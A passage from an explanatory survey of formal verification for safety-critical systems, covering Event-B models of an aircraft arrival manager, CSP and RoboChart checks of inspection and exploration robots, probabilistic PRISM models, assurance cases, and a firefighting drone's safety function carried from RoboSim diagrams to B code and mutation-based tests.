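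| M7–M9 | Mouse movements, clicks, drags and releases | 390 | 22 |
| M10 | The pixels that each item on the screen occupies | 307 | 125 |
| Total | | 755 | 149 |

Although M0 contains very little, it already ensures that only AMAN can add aircraft to the sequence or remove them. Every event that a later machine introduces must refine *skip*, so it cannot change the set of scheduled aircraft. The events for moving, holding and blocking are all introduced this way.

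Rodin proved 606 of the 755 proof obligations automatically, about 80%, and the team proved the rest by hand. The machines up to M5, which contain all the scheduling rules, account for 33 obligations. Most of the effort went into the screen, and M10 took about as much work as all the earlier machines together. In M10 each aircraft's label covers 7,000 pixels, and the team proved that no two labels overlap. The team has not yet modelled the dragging of aircraft at this level.

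Work on M10 also exposed mistakes in the earlier machines. For example, the team had assumed that the item under the mouse pointer changes only when the controller moves the mouse. But an update can place a new aircraft's label under a stationary pointer, so a controller could click on an aircraft that had only just appeared there. To correct such assumptions, the team had to change machines as far back as M4.

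### Keeping landings three minutes apart

The specification requires at least three minutes between landings. M1 stores a landing time for each scheduled aircraft, counted in minutes from now. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
variable    land                     (landing times of the scheduled aircraft)
invariant   |land(a) − land(b)| ≥ 3  for any two different aircraft a, b in land

event Move_Aircraft                  (the controller)
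    any p, t where p is in land
               and |land(a) − t| ≥ 3  for every other aircraft a in land
    then land(p) := t

event AMAN_Update                    (the automatic scheduler)
    any new where |new(a) − new(b)| ≥ 3  for any two different aircraft a, b in new
    then land := new
```

Move_Aircraft preserves the invariant because any two different aircraft are still at least three minutes apart after the event. If neither is p, their times have not changed, and they were at least three minutes apart before. If one is p, its time is now t, which the guard requires to be at least three minutes from the time of every other aircraft. For example, with landings at minutes 10, 14 and 20, the controller can move the last aircraft to minute 17 but not to 16.

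For AMAN_Update the proof is trivial, because the guard already contains the invariant for the new schedule.

### A scheduler that may choose anything permitted

M1 models the automatic scheduler with a single event, AMAN_Update. Its parameter *new* can be any schedule that satisfies the guard, and the model contains no radar or weather data from which to calculate one. Later machines add conditions, such as a ban on landing in a blocked minute, but they still do not determine which schedule is chosen. The proof covers every permitted schedule, however it is chosen. An airport could therefore replace a simple queue with an optimisation program or a neural network, and the proof would still apply as long as the new schedules satisfied the guard.

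The guard of the train's sensor event in the first section hid a dangerous assumption in the same way. The guard of AMAN_Update is less worrying because a short program can sort the landing times, compare neighbours and reject any schedule with a gap of less than three minutes, whereas nobody can tell from a sensor reading alone whether it overstates the free track. An implementation would need this check because the model has no event for a schedule that breaks the rule. The separation of the scheduled times would then no longer depend on the quality of the predictor. If the program kept rejecting schedules, the timeout in M5 would alert the controller.

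The guard does not ensure that aircraft can keep to these times. An update would satisfy the guard even if it scheduled a landing in the next minute for an aircraft still 200 kilometres away, or removed every aircraft from the sequence. Even sensible predictions have errors. If one aircraft lands a minute late and the next a minute early, a planned gap of three minutes shrinks to one. A margin like the one for the train's sensor would help. If every aircraft lands within e minutes of its planned time, planned gaps of 3 + 2e minutes guarantee actual gaps of at least three minutes.

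The same gap affects a requirement that lets AMAN refuse a move if the aircraft would have to fly faster than it can. The model contains no aircraft speeds, so the team replayed scenarios in which the controller moves an aircraft forward and AMAN then moves it back or removes it. These scenarios show that the model permits a refusal, but not that a real predictor would refuse at the right time.

### Properties that invariants cannot express

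One requirement is that aircraft can be added to the sequence. An invariant cannot express this, because it describes single states and the requirement concerns what can happen next. The team therefore used temporal logic and checked the formulas with ProB, which explores the model's states.

Its first formula stated that if the schedule changes infinitely often, new aircraft appear in it infinitely often. A run in which the schedule never changes satisfies this trivially, so the formula does not establish that an aircraft could have been added during such a run. The team therefore added formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), which can refer to alternative continuations of a run:

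```
AG ( number of scheduled aircraft = i   ⇒   EX ( number of scheduled aircraft > i ) )
```

AG means "in every reachable state" and EX means "in at least one possible next state". Checking one such formula for each i below the maximum number of aircraft shows that AMAN can always add an aircraft unless the sequence is full.

ProB checked this on M0, but the result does not automatically carry over to the later machines. Refinement preserves prohibitions on a system's behaviour, but it may remove behaviour that was possible before. From M7 on, for instance, AMAN cannot update the schedule while the controller is dragging an aircraft, so no next step from those states adds an aircraft.

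ProB could exhaustively check only very small versions of the model. The controller can block any of 45 minutes, which alone gives 2⁴⁵ combinations, or about 35 trillion. Even with three aircraft and a display of 15 minutes, ProB could not finish M3 within an hour. With two aircraft and five minutes, it explored all 687,169 states of M9 in six and a half minutes. The team also used these small versions to look for deadlocks, since Rodin generates no proof obligations about them.

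### Wrong and missing requirements

According to the specification, nobody can move an aircraft into a blocked minute. The team first wrote this as the invariant that no scheduled landing falls in a blocked minute. They could not prove it, and ProB found a counterexample in which the controller blocks a minute that already contains an aircraft. The team considered forbidding this, but on rereading the specification they found that the controller is allowed to do it and that AMAN should deal with the aircraft at the next update. The final invariant therefore applies only once AMAN has processed all the blocked minutes.

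This weaker invariant no longer captures the whole requirement. While one conflict awaits the next update, the invariant would still hold if the controller moved a second aircraft into a blocked minute. The guard of Move_Aircraft prevents that move, but the list of proved invariants does not show this. The team also used ProB to draw a state diagram of a two-aircraft version, and saw that no move leads from a conflict-free state to one with a conflict.

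The team made a different kind of error with aircraft on hold. It wrote a check that these aircraft leave the landing sequence and that the three-minute rule stops applying to them. The check failed, and the team was about to change the model when it noticed that a figure in the specification showed an aircraft on hold that still had a landing time. The model was right, so the team dropped the check.

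Other problems came to light as the team worked out how to test each requirement:

- The specification did not settle whether an update may interrupt a controller who is moving an aircraft. Palanque and Campos decided that the controller has priority and revised the text.
- "AMAN" could mean the automatic scheduler alone or the scheduler and its screen. After ten seconds without an update, it was therefore unclear whether the screen should still work.
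- "Landing sequence" and "arrival sequence" turned out to be two names for the same list.

Because the controller has priority, AMAN cannot update the schedule during an interaction, which Vu notes could in theory last several minutes. Applying the ten-second rule literally would then produce a failure report even though AMAN is working normally.

The team also turned the model into a prototype that people can use without reading Event-B. ProB shows a drawing of the AMAN screen, and clicking on it triggers the matching event in the model. The simulator SimB, which the Düsseldorf group also uses to test learned driving agents, triggers an update every ten seconds and adds new aircraft at random, with invented probabilities. The prototype revealed that the team had misread a figure. At 9:03, a landing planned for 9:05 appeared at 2 in the prototype, which counts minutes from the current time,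 but at 5 in the specification, which uses minutes past the hour. Counting the events in the recorded test scenarios also showed that none of the scenarios for M3 put an aircraft on hold.

Most of these faults were gaps in a document, and the modellers, who call themselves non-experts in air traffic control, found them by trying to be exact. Other teams also needed help with the text. Glässer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorous State-Based Methods*, report that five teams submitted models and that Palanque and Campos answered almost a hundred questions. A trial with working controllers would instead test whether the system described in the document suits their job.

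### A second model with different answers

*Modeling and Verifying an Arrival Manager Using Event-B* (Mammar and Leuschel, 2023) describes another submission in Event-B. Mammar developed the model in Paris. Leuschel, who also belongs to the Düsseldorf group, only helped validate and verify it. The model has eight machines and 349 proof obligations. Rodin proved 124 of these automatically, and proving the rest took about a week. The rest were harder partly because the model keeps a running clock and stores earlier states of the schedule, so that invariants can compare a schedule with the one before it.

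Both teams discharged all their proof obligations, but their models behave differently. Suppose two aircraft are due at minutes 10 and 20, and the controller moves the later one to minute 12. The Düsseldorf model does not allow the move, because the gap would be only two minutes. The Paris model accepts the move as a request, and at the next update AMAN also moves the other aircraft to restore the separation. A controller might well prefer this, or might object to the software moving an aircraft that nobody had chosen to move.

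An invariant in the Paris model guarantees that an aircraft on hold leaves the sequence at the next update. The Düsseldorf model allows AMAN to remove the aircraft at any later update or to give it a new time, so nothing ensures that it ever leaves. If AMAN stops, the Paris model disables every other event, while the Düsseldorf model keeps the screen working, although the controller is not supposed to use it.

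The Paris model also gives the automatic scheduler less freedom. For fairness, Mammar and Leuschel added a rule of their own that aircraft receive landing times in the order they requested them. A predictor that let a fast aircraft overtake a slow one to use the runway better could satisfy the Düsseldorf model but would violate this rule.

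## Inspection and exploration robots checked with CSP

Requirements for a mobile robot concern the order of events more often than those for the arrival manager, most of which describe what a correct schedule looks like. For example, the robot must stop after a command, slow down after a warning, or turn after it meets an obstacle. CSP can state such requirements directly because its specifications are themselves processes.

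The Subterranean Tunnel Autonomous Inspection Robot (ST_AIR) can meet gas, incoming water, unstable slopes, corrosion and poor visibility. In *Model-driven assurance for robotic controllers*, Rafiq, Bishop and Watson (2026) started from an analysis of these hazards, turned the results into formal properties, and used an established toolchain to check them automatically on models of the robot's controllers. The verified models cover 29 behaviours that follow from the hazards or the mission.

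Rafiq and colleagues first verified the mission logic and the safety logic separately and then verified the two running together. The second step matters because two controllers that work alone can block each other. Suppose that a mission controller measures the gas when the robot arrives at a new stretch of tunnel and then waits for clearance, while the safety controller gives clearance first and expects the measurement afterwards:

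```
MISSION = arrive → measure → clear → MISSION
SAFETY  = clear → measure → SAFETY
```

MISSION and SAFETY each run forever on their own, but when combined they must synchronise on *measure* and *clear*. After *arrive*, MISSION offers only *measure* and SAFETY offers only *clear*, so neither event can occur and the robot stops permanently. A deadlock check returns the trace ⟨*arrive*⟩. Swapping the two events in SAFETY removes the deadlock.

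Restrictions on the order of events do carry over from a component to the combined system. SAFETY takes part in every measure and clear event, so the combined system can perform these events only in an order that SAFETY allows, whatever the mission controller does. A team can therefore check such restrictions on the small safety controller alone, and check the combined system only for deadlocks and for properties that involve both controllers.

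### From diagrams to processes

Many robot engineers draw state machines, but few write CSP. RoboChart is a diagram language, based on state machines, for robot control software. Its editor, RoboTool, translates the diagrams into CSP. Miyazawa (2019) defines what each diagram means in CSP and in a timed dialect of it, so that FDR can check the translated models.

A complete RoboChart model, called a module, contains a robotic platform and one or more controllers. The platform lists the hardware features that the software can use, such as sensor events and an operation for stopping the wheels. Each controller contains one or more state machines, which run in parallel and exchange events with each other and with the platform.

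Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, use RoboChart to model a small wheeled robot in a nuclear storage facility. The robot visits four waypoints in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. The scenario is illustrative, and its software has three controllers:

- The navigator chooses the next waypoint and classifies each radiation reading as green, amber or red.
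- The safety wrapper forwards or blocks commands from the navigator and the human operator, depending on the radiation.
- The ground pilot carries out the approved commands.

The wrapper starts in Patrol mode, in which the robot drives at full speed. An amber reading switches it to Caution mode, in which the robot continues slowly, and a red reading switches it to Emergency Retrieval mode, in which the robot halts and waits for recovery. The wrapper ignores the operator's commands in both Caution and Emergency Retrieval modes. Unlike a stopped train, which is nearly always safe, this robot stops where the radiation is critical, and somebody may have to fetch it. FDR can check that the wrapper follows the rule, but whether the rule is the right one is a question for validation.

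RoboTool has ready-made checks for deadlock, divergence, termination and whether the software can reach a given state, and they require no knowledge of CSP. The reachability check is useful because any requirement about Caution mode holds trivially if the robot can never enter that mode. Abeywickrama and colleagues checked that the wrapper's state machine is free of deadlock and deterministic, meaning that after a given trace it either always accepts an event or always refuses it. FDR explored 209 states for each check, with 415 transitions in the untimed version and 624 in the timed one.

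For the robot's specific requirements, they wrote specifications in CSP. These require, for example, that the robot visit the waypoints in order, that the wrapper block the operator's commands outside Patrol mode, and that a low battery end the mission. One specification ties each radiation reading to a speed, where 2 is full speed and 0 is a halt. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
SPEEDS =  reading.green → speed.2 → SPEEDS
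       □  reading.amber → speed.1 → SPEEDS
       □  reading.red   → speed.0 → SPEEDS
       □  any request or steering command → SPEEDS
```

The check compares only traces, so a wrapper that receives a red reading and then does nothing would pass it. That wrapper would fail the deadlock check, which requires it always to offer some event. SPEEDS allows only speed.0 after a red reading, so a wrapper that passes both checks must offer speed.0.

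The speed that SPEEDS permits also depends only on the latest reading. If the wrapper accepted a green reading after a red one, the only permitted next event would be speed.2, and the robot would drive at full speed. But another requirement keeps the wrapper in Emergency Retrieval mode until the mission ends. A wrapper can satisfy both requirements only by refusing green and amber readings once it has received a red one.

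### A robot that must stop at once

Ordinary traces don't record timing, so RoboTool also translates models into a timed dialect called tock-CSP, in which each tock event marks the passing of one unit of time. The designers choose the length of that unit, such as a millisecond or a second. In the trace ⟨cmd, tock, tock, stop⟩, two units pass between the command and the stop. If the robot must stop immediately, no tock may occur between cmd and stop.

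RoboStar's *Exploration*, by the group at the University of York that develops RoboChart, works through such a requirement for a robot that searches for its charging station and avoids obstacles. Once the robot receives a command, it must stop. With shorter names and one operator written in words, the specification is:

```
STOPPING = stop.call → stop.return → SKIP

R1 = CHAOS until cmd, then STOPPING ; TSTOP         (timed)

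check:   R1 ⊑FD System
```

In the first line, the software calls the platform's stop operation, the operation returns, and SKIP marks a successful end. This line is outside the timed part of the specification and contains no tock, so no time may pass during the call.

The second line begins with CHAOS, a process that may perform or refuse any event at any moment. The specification therefore allows the robot to do anything before the command. As soon as cmd occurs, STOPPING replaces CHAOS and is followed by TSTOP, which only lets time pass.

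The third line asks FDR whether System, the timed CSP translation of the RoboChart model, refines R1 in the failures-divergences model. Three kinds of faulty robot would fail:

- A robot that hesitates has the trace ⟨cmd, tock⟩, which R1 lacks.
- A robot that drives on has a trace in which a movement follows cmd, which R1 also lacks.
- A robot that freezes after the command can refuse stop.call, which R1 cannot do at that point.

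The actual check also wraps the processes in a function that gives internal steps priority over tock. Otherwise the model could let time pass while internal steps were still pending, and FDR would report delays that are not in the design.

A robot that never accepts a command also passes the check, because CHAOS may refuse cmd forever. R1 governs what happens after the robot accepts a command. If the designers also want the robot to always be ready for a command, they need a second requirement.

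The first version of the design passed this check and a similar one, which requires the robot to flash its lights and stop when it finds the charging station. It failed two others:

| Requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: stop after a command | pass | pass | pass |
| R2: flash and stop at the charging station | pass | pass | pass |
| R3: turn or reverse at an obstacle | fail, then pass with an added assumption | pass | pass |
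| R4: read the odometer as soon as an obstacle appears | fail | fail | pass |

The odometer measures how far the robot has travelled, which helps the software work out whether the robot is stuck. R3 does not concern the odometer, so the check hides its readings and treats them as internal activity. FDR found a divergence after visiting six states. Once the robot met an obstacle, the software could read the odometer endlessly without any time passing. RoboStar attributed this to an unreasonable assumption in the model, since no real robot takes infinitely many readings in an instant. The design passed with a limit of two readings per unit of time.

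R4 failed because of a fault in the design. FDR returned a run in which the robot moves forward, detects an obstacle on its left and changes direction before it reads the odometer. Version 2 reads the odometer on entering the states that handle obstacles, before the robot turns. This change also made the limit on readings unnecessary for R3. R4 still failed, because it requires an immediate reading and FDR found a run in which a tock came first. Version 3 gives the reading a deadline of zero time units and passes all four checks.

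That deadline assumes that the odometer responds quickly enough. In tock-CSP, a deadline prevents tock from occurring until the event has happened, so time in the model cannot advance until the odometer responds. Time advances regardless on a real robot, so the result holds there only if the odometer responds within the time unit the designers chose.

### Three numbers and no physics

To make the checks feasible, RoboStar restricted all natural and real numbers in the model to 0, 1 and 2, and set its five constants, such as the turning time and the battery life, to 1. Two odometer readings can then differ by 0, 1 or 2, so a comparison with the limit of 1 can still be true or false. But an error that appears only when the odometer exceeds 1,000 cannot occur in this model, so the four passed checks do not rule it out.

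Even small diagrams can produce large state spaces. Yan and colleagues checked the voltage controller of a painting robot whose RoboChart model has seven states and ten transitions. To check one requirement, FDR explored 210,022 states and 4.7 million transitions. Their model of an underwater vehicle's safety monitor has only five states, but FDR could not check it because it has real-valued parameters. They instead used Isabelle to prove that the monitor cannot deadlock.

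RoboChart also reduces sensors to events. In the exploration robot, *obstacle.left* may arrive at any moment, and the checks cover every order in which it can arrive, including false alarms. But nothing in the model connects the event to an obstacle. If the sensor misses a glass wall, the event never occurs, and the software still satisfies R3 and R4 when the robot drives into the glass. The same is true if a neural network produces the event from a camera image. The network is not in the model, so its accuracy does not affect FDR's results.

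The RoboChart model also leaves out the actuators. R1 establishes that the software calls the stop operation at once, but a robot travelling at 1 metre per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared still rolls another 25 centimetres. The engineers who verified the train protection zones had to include braking distance in their proof, whereas in RoboChart the movement ends when the operation returns. *RoboWorld* (Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) brings the environment into the verification by offering a restricted form of English, with a formal meaning, in which roboticists can write their assumptions about it.

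### How likely a failure is

CSP can express that a red reading is possible, but not that it is rare. To include probabilities, Abeywickrama and colleagues built a second model of the nuclear robot in the probabilistic checker PRISM. On each move, the robot has a 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone. Otherwise, at the next waypoint it takes a reading, which has a 90% chance of being green, 8% amber and 2% red. The battery starts at 100% and loses 20 percentage points per move at full speed or 10 at reduced speed. If the charge is below 30% before a move, the robot aborts the mission.

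The chance of completing all four moves with green readings only is

```
(0.99 × 0.90)⁴  ≈  0.63
```

PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such runs, including those with amber readings. It can also calculate averages, such as the expected number of moves or time in Caution mode. For a real site, somebody has to estimate the input percentages, and an error in them carries over to every answer.

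By the same figures, even a mission that goes perfectly ends with the battery below the designers' safe threshold of 30%. Four moves at full speed reduce the charge from 100% to 20%. The robot still makes the last move because it checks the battery only before each move, and at that point it has 40%.

One of the published formulas also fails to match its description. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that an amber reading always triggers Caution mode:

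```
P ≥ 1 [ F ( reading = amber  and  mode = Caution ) ]
```

F means "eventually", so the formula requires a mission to reach, with probability 1, a state with an amber reading in Caution mode. But 63% of missions have only green readings, so the formula is false even if the wrapper works perfectly. The intended property is that the wrapper changes mode whenever a reading is amber. The formula for red readings has the same flaw.

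Yan and colleagues used PRISM to check a robot that carries mail between eight offices and recharges at a ninth location. Its battery lasts 20 moves. They required the probability of running out of power to be below 0.5 at each office, and PRISM confirmed this for all eight. Each check covered 643,972 states and took 40 to 44 seconds on a modest computer.

This requirement sets a separate limit for each office, so a robot could pass the check even if it ran out of power on every tour and never finished its work. If it ran out equally often at each of the eight offices, the probability of this happening at any one of them would be 0.125. A limit on the total probability would exclude such a robot.

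### From a check to a safety argument

A regulator approving a robot needs to know what a passed check contributes to safety. An assurance case sets this out as a structured argument. It divides a general claim, such as "the control system is acceptably safe", into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly, and it records the assumptions made. Safety standards for cars and military equipment commonly require such a case. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, as a tree of claims with the evidence at the bottom.

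Keeping the tree up to date is laborious, because any change to the design can invalidate evidence. Yan and colleagues automate most of this work:

1. An engineer rewrites a requirement using a fixed sentence template, for example "When A occurs, B shall also be seen".
2. A program turns the sentence into a formal property of the RoboChart model.
3. RoboTool has FDR, PRISM or Isabelle check the property.
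4. A second program attaches the result to the matching claim and removes the old result.

Step 1 takes five to ten minutes per requirement. Generating the properties and attaching the results took less than a second in each of the four case studies, not counting the checks. If a check fails, the assurance case records the failure but not the counterexample, which the engineer has to look up in the checking tool.

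Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a plug-in that does something similar for PRISM. Whenever someone saves the properties file, the plug-in reruns PRISM and rebuilds the argument, with one claim for each property, supported by its formula and result. Engineers still have to link FDR results by hand. The plug-in cannot detect when a formula differs from its description, so a reviewer has to compare the two.

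A template can introduce the same kind of mismatch. One of Yan's examples is a robot that searches for dangerous gas, with the requirement "If a dangerous gas is detected, the robot shall flag to report the detection." The template translates this into a process that, after a detection, allows only further detections or dropping the flag. Because FDR compares only traces, a robot passes even if it detects gas and then does nothing, and the assurance case would list the requirement as implemented.

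Yan and colleagues chose the traces model because they were interested in safety properties. They also compared the generated properties with ones experts had written by hand in earlier projects, and the tools returned the same verdicts for both. This is good evidence that the program fills in the templates correctly, but weaker evidence that a template captures what an engineer means by "shall", since the experts may have made the same choice. For the gas detector, checking refusals as well as traces would be closer to the requirement's wording.

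### How common these checks are

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that apply formal methods to robots and autonomous vehicles, selected from 20,764 search results. Of these papers, 130 use model checking and 18 use theorem proving. Most describe the robot as a system of states and transitions. Only five describe it in a process algebra such as CSP, and only four in a set-based notation such as Event-B.

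These figures probably underestimate both families. Azaiez and colleagues did not search Springer's database, although Springer publishes the proceedings of many formal methods conferences, and they could export only 999 results from Google Scholar. Their search terms also named model checking and theorem proving. However, an earlier survey also found a general preference for automatic checking over proof. Learned components appear in 31 of the papers, with at most six such papers even in 2024.

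Use in industry is harder to measure. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report on a June 2024 workshop of 30 specialists in verification and robotics. They conclude that techniques well known in academia could already address some of the field's problems but have not entered regular practice. They also find existing modelling languages too limited for autonomous systems, which combine software with continuous movement and an uncertain environment.

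One of the workshop's case studies, a robot arm for grasping space debris, shows that a model can miss hardware limitations. The arm's engineers combined proofs about the software with runtime monitoring. On a physical testbed, hardware limitations interfered with some requirements that had appeared to hold in simulation.

According to Farrell and colleagues, most autonomous systems in use today operate under tight restrictions. A maintenance robot for solar farms, for example, works inside a fence and has little contact with people. Such restrictions make models like those of the tunnel and nuclear robots more useful, because the robot is less likely to meet something its designers never represented as an event.

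## A firefighting drone from verified design to running code

The checks on the tunnel, nuclear and exploration robots apply to models, but a robot runs code. A programmer who writes that code by hand from a diagram can introduce errors that no check on the diagram would find. In *Engineering safe robotics software from simulation models via RoboSim*, Ribeiro, Almeida and colleagues follow one small program, the safety function of a firefighting drone, from the hazards it addresses to the processor that runs it.

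The drone patrols a list of GPS positions around a building. It finds fires by processing images from a thermal camera and a depth camera, then lines up with the fire and sprays water from a nozzle on a pole. One computer handles the sensors and the autopilot, a microcontroller aims the nozzle, and a separate computer runs the safety function.

Ribeiro and colleagues break each hazard down into a source of harm, a trigger and a target. If the radio link fails, the source is a heavy aircraft with spinning propellers, the trigger is interference or distance, and the targets are the people below. An empty battery endangers the same people, so the safety function has to send the drone back to its base in either case. The function has three inputs: a signal that the mission has started, a signal that the battery voltage is above a threshold, and a stream of bits from the base. Its single output,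 *proceed*, is on while the mission may continue. When it is off, the flight software must return the drone to base.

The mission can resume if the radio link recovers, but a low-battery alarm lasts until someone recharges and restarts the drone. The safety computer's output is also off when the computer has no power, so a power failure there sends the drone home, much as a broken track circuit stops trains.

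The safety function takes no input from the cameras, so it works the same way however well the drone recognises fires. But it cannot determine whether the voltage threshold leaves enough charge to fly home against the wind. The design also assumes that the base does not move and the route has no obstacles.

### Reading inputs in cycles

A RoboChart model can react to an event the moment it occurs. Control software usually works in cycles instead: it reads its inputs, computes, writes its outputs and waits for the next cycle. If an event occurs during the wait, the program can learn of it only from a register, a memory cell that it reads at the start of the next cycle. Suppose a robot with a cycle of 100 milliseconds receives three short obstacle signals:

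```
time (ms)             0         100        200        300
program reads         |          |          |          |
obstacle signals         30         120 170
value read            no         yes        yes        no
```

The program responds to the signal at 30 ms after a 70 ms delay. The signals at 120 and 170 ms produce a single "yes", so the program detects one obstacle instead of two. If the register shows only the sensor's current state, the program misses all three signals.

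Storing signals can also cause trouble. *Verified Simulation for Robotics* (Cavalcanti, Sampaio and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that detects a second obstacle while turning away from the first. The stored signal may still matter after a quick turn, but after a slow one the obstacle may no longer be in the way. If two different events arrive in the same cycle, the design may allow either to go first, but the program needs a rule for choosing.

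### Comparing a cyclic program with its design

RoboSim, from the group that develops RoboChart, is a diagram language for cyclic software. Its state machines look like RoboChart's, but inputs are yes-or-no variables, sometimes with a value attached. A marker called *exec* shows where each cycle's work ends. The program collects its outputs during the cycle and writes them at the end. RoboTool translates the diagram into tock-CSP, with events for reading and writing registers.

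FDR cannot compare such a model directly with a RoboChart design, because the design has an event *obstacle* where the program has a reading of "yes". Cavalcanti and colleagues bridge the gap with three processes that express what programmers of cyclic software usually take for granted:

- INPUTS links events to readings. An input event can occur in the design only if the program has read "yes" for it, and at most once per reading.
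- OUTPUTS links the design's outputs to register writes and keeps them in order.
- CYCLE confines all events to the start of a cycle, after which p time units pass without any. It also allows each output at most once per cycle.

These processes run in parallel with the design, and the result is the specification for the program:

```
SPEC = DESIGN in parallel with INPUTS, OUTPUTS and CYCLE(p)

check:   SPEC with the design's own events hidden  ⊑FD  PROGRAM
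```

If the check succeeds, the design, with events restricted to the start of each cycle, allows every sequence of readings and writings in the RoboSim model. The program must also accept and produce events wherever the specification requires it.

Some designs do not fit a given cycle length. One of the examples is a robot that drives forward, stops at an obstacle, turns for three time units and drives on. A turn that begins at time 4 has to end at time 7, but with a cycle of two units the program can act only at 6 and 8. The design requires an action at 7 and CYCLE forbids it, so SPEC deadlocks. FDR can test a cycle length by checking SPEC for deadlock before anyone writes the program. For this robot, lengths of 1 and 3 work.

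The same check exposed a fault in the robot's first design. If the robot starts in front of an obstacle, that design calls the *move* operation to drive forward and immediately calls it again to turn, but a cyclic program cannot call the same operation twice in one cycle. Cavalcanti and colleagues fixed this by making the robot wait one time unit after it starts to move. Their refinement check also caught errors they had deliberately put into the RoboSim model, such as swapped conditions and an extra transition that let the robot ignore an obstacle.

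A pass means less for the real robot than for the model. The exploration robot in the previous section must stop immediately after a command. In a cyclic program, "immediately" means in the cycle that reads the command, so with a cycle of 100 ms, a robot moving at 1 metre per second can travel another 10 centimetres before the software reacts. The turning robot passes the check with a cycle of three units, but someone still has to show that its sensor detects obstacles far enough ahead for such a long gap between readings.

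### Checking the drone's safety function

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the safety function directly in RoboSim, so they had no RoboChart design to compare it with. They checked it against specifications in tock-CSP instead. Simplified, the one for the battery reads:

```
OK    =  battery.high → (proceed.on or proceed.off or no output) → tock → OK
      □  battery.low  → proceed.off → tock → ALARM

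ALARM =  battery.high or battery.low → proceed.off → tock → ALARM
```

After one low reading, the output must be off in that cycle and every later one, even if the voltage recovers. FDR compares failures and divergences as well as traces, so a program that did nothing after a low reading would not pass.

The radio check requires the program to recognise a repeating pattern of bits, here 1 followed by 0. A broken link may leave the input stuck at one value, which does not match the pattern. With a timeout of two cycles, the program has to respond as follows:

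| Cycle | Expected bit | Received bit | Cycles since last full pattern | *proceed* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | unchanged |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | on |
| 3 (link fails) | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 | on |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | off |
| 6 (link recovers) | 1 | 1 | more than 2 | unchanged |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | more than 2 | on |

The safety function passed both checks, as well as checks for deadlock freedom, divergence freedom and determinism. The battery and radio checks assume that every input delivers a value in every cycle, and the radio check also assumes a charged battery. FDR needs fixed constants, so the results apply only to this two-bit pattern and the chosen timeout.

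### From the diagram to two processors

The safety function is meant to run on the CLEARSY Safety Platform, a small computer programmed in B. Ribeiro and colleagues use B mainly as a programming language, whereas the engineers of Paris line 14 refined an abstract B specification into code. They translate the RoboSim diagram into assignments and conditions in B, and the specification of each resulting operation gives only the types of the variables it may change. Proving that the operations meet these specifications would therefore not establish the battery rule, which depends on the FDR check and the accuracy of the translation.

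The argument for the translation is that RoboSim and the platform have the same structure: both read inputs, compute and write outputs. The B program starts a new RoboSim cycle whenever the platform's clock shows that enough time has passed. If each cycle's work finishes within that cycle, the code should preserve the order of inputs and outputs and the cycle in which each occurs.

The translation is still done by hand, though a tool is in development. RoboTool helps look for mistakes by generating forbidden traces, which are sequences of events in which the model allows every event but the last. ProB then checks that the B program cannot perform them. This check covers only the generated traces, so it is closer to testing than to a proof of refinement.

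The B code printed in the tutorial appears to contain a mistake of the kind this method is used to find. When the battery reading is low, the code enters the alarm state but does not turn the output off until the next cycle, although the specification requires it to do so in the same cycle. The code as printed therefore does not satisfy the rule that FDR checked on the diagram, though a delay of one short cycle hardly matters for a battery.

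Several other layers lie between the B program and the drone's flight:

| Layer | Possible fault | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers | Wrong machine code | Two separate toolchains each produce a version of the program |
| Processors and memory | Wrong result or changed bit | Two processors, whose memory the platform compares every 50 ms |
| Operating system | Interference with the program | The platform has none |
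| Timing | Work does not fit into a cycle | Execution-time analysis, which the tutorial leaves out |
| Flight computer and autopilot | Failure to return to base | None in the safety function |

If the two versions or the two processors disagree, the platform turns off all outputs, which sends the drone home. This comparison cannot catch an error in the translation to B, because both versions come from the same B program. It also cannot help if the flight computer does not act on the signal. That computer also handles the sensors, and the proof does not cover its software or drivers.

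### Turning inserted faults into tests

Testing the finished robot can catch errors in these outer layers if the tests are well chosen. In *Testing Robots using CSP*, Cavalcanti, Baxter and colleagues (2019) generate such tests by inserting faults into a model. Their example is a simpler drone that takes off, flies until it finds a person or vehicle, lands to deliver supplies, and flies back.

The tool Wodel applied nine kinds of change to the RoboChart model, such as deleting an action or redirecting a transition, and produced 58 valid faulty models, or mutants. FDR then checked whether each mutant refined the original. Five did, so they were of no use for tests. FDR returned a counterexample for each of the other 53.

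In one mutant, the drone can leave the delivery state too early. FDR found the trace

```
⟨switchOn, takeoff, tock, move, found, land⟩   followed by   takeoff
```

The original model allows everything up to the landing but forbids an immediate takeoff, which would leave no time for the delivery. To turn this trace into a test, a tester guides the real drone through it and watches what the drone does after landing. The drone fails if it takes off at once and passes if it does not. If it deviates from the trace earlier, for example by never taking off in the first place, the test is inconclusive. In another counterexample, the drone tries to turn back while still on the ground, which could damage it.

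A failed test always reveals behaviour that the model forbids, but passing all 53 tests does not show that the drone is correct, because they target only the inserted faults. *Mutation Testing for RoboChart* (Hierons, Gazda and Gomez-Abajo, 2021) likewise guarantees only that its tests find certain faults. Some tests are also hard to stage. FDR returns the shortest counterexample, so the drone in the trace above finds its target as soon as it has taken off, whereas a real target would be some distance away.

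Cyclic software causes another problem, because it reads all its inputs before it produces any output. A test that begins by waiting for an output would be inconclusive every time. Cavalcanti and Hierons (2023), in *Challenges in testing of cyclic systems*, propose converting the traces. For a robot that must not drive straight on after it detects an obstacle, the conversion looks like this, with the forbidden event after the bar:

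```
design     move, tock, obstacle  |  move
program    read no, write move, tock, read yes  |  write move
```

Some tests have no useful counterpart. If a cycle lasts two time units, the program never reads its inputs one unit into a cycle, so it cannot follow the trace above. A test that forbids an input is also useless, because the program reads every register in every cycle, even if it ignores the value. Cavalcanti and Hierons left the formal definition of the conversion, and a proof that the converted tests are sufficient, to later work.

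### The same code on two robots

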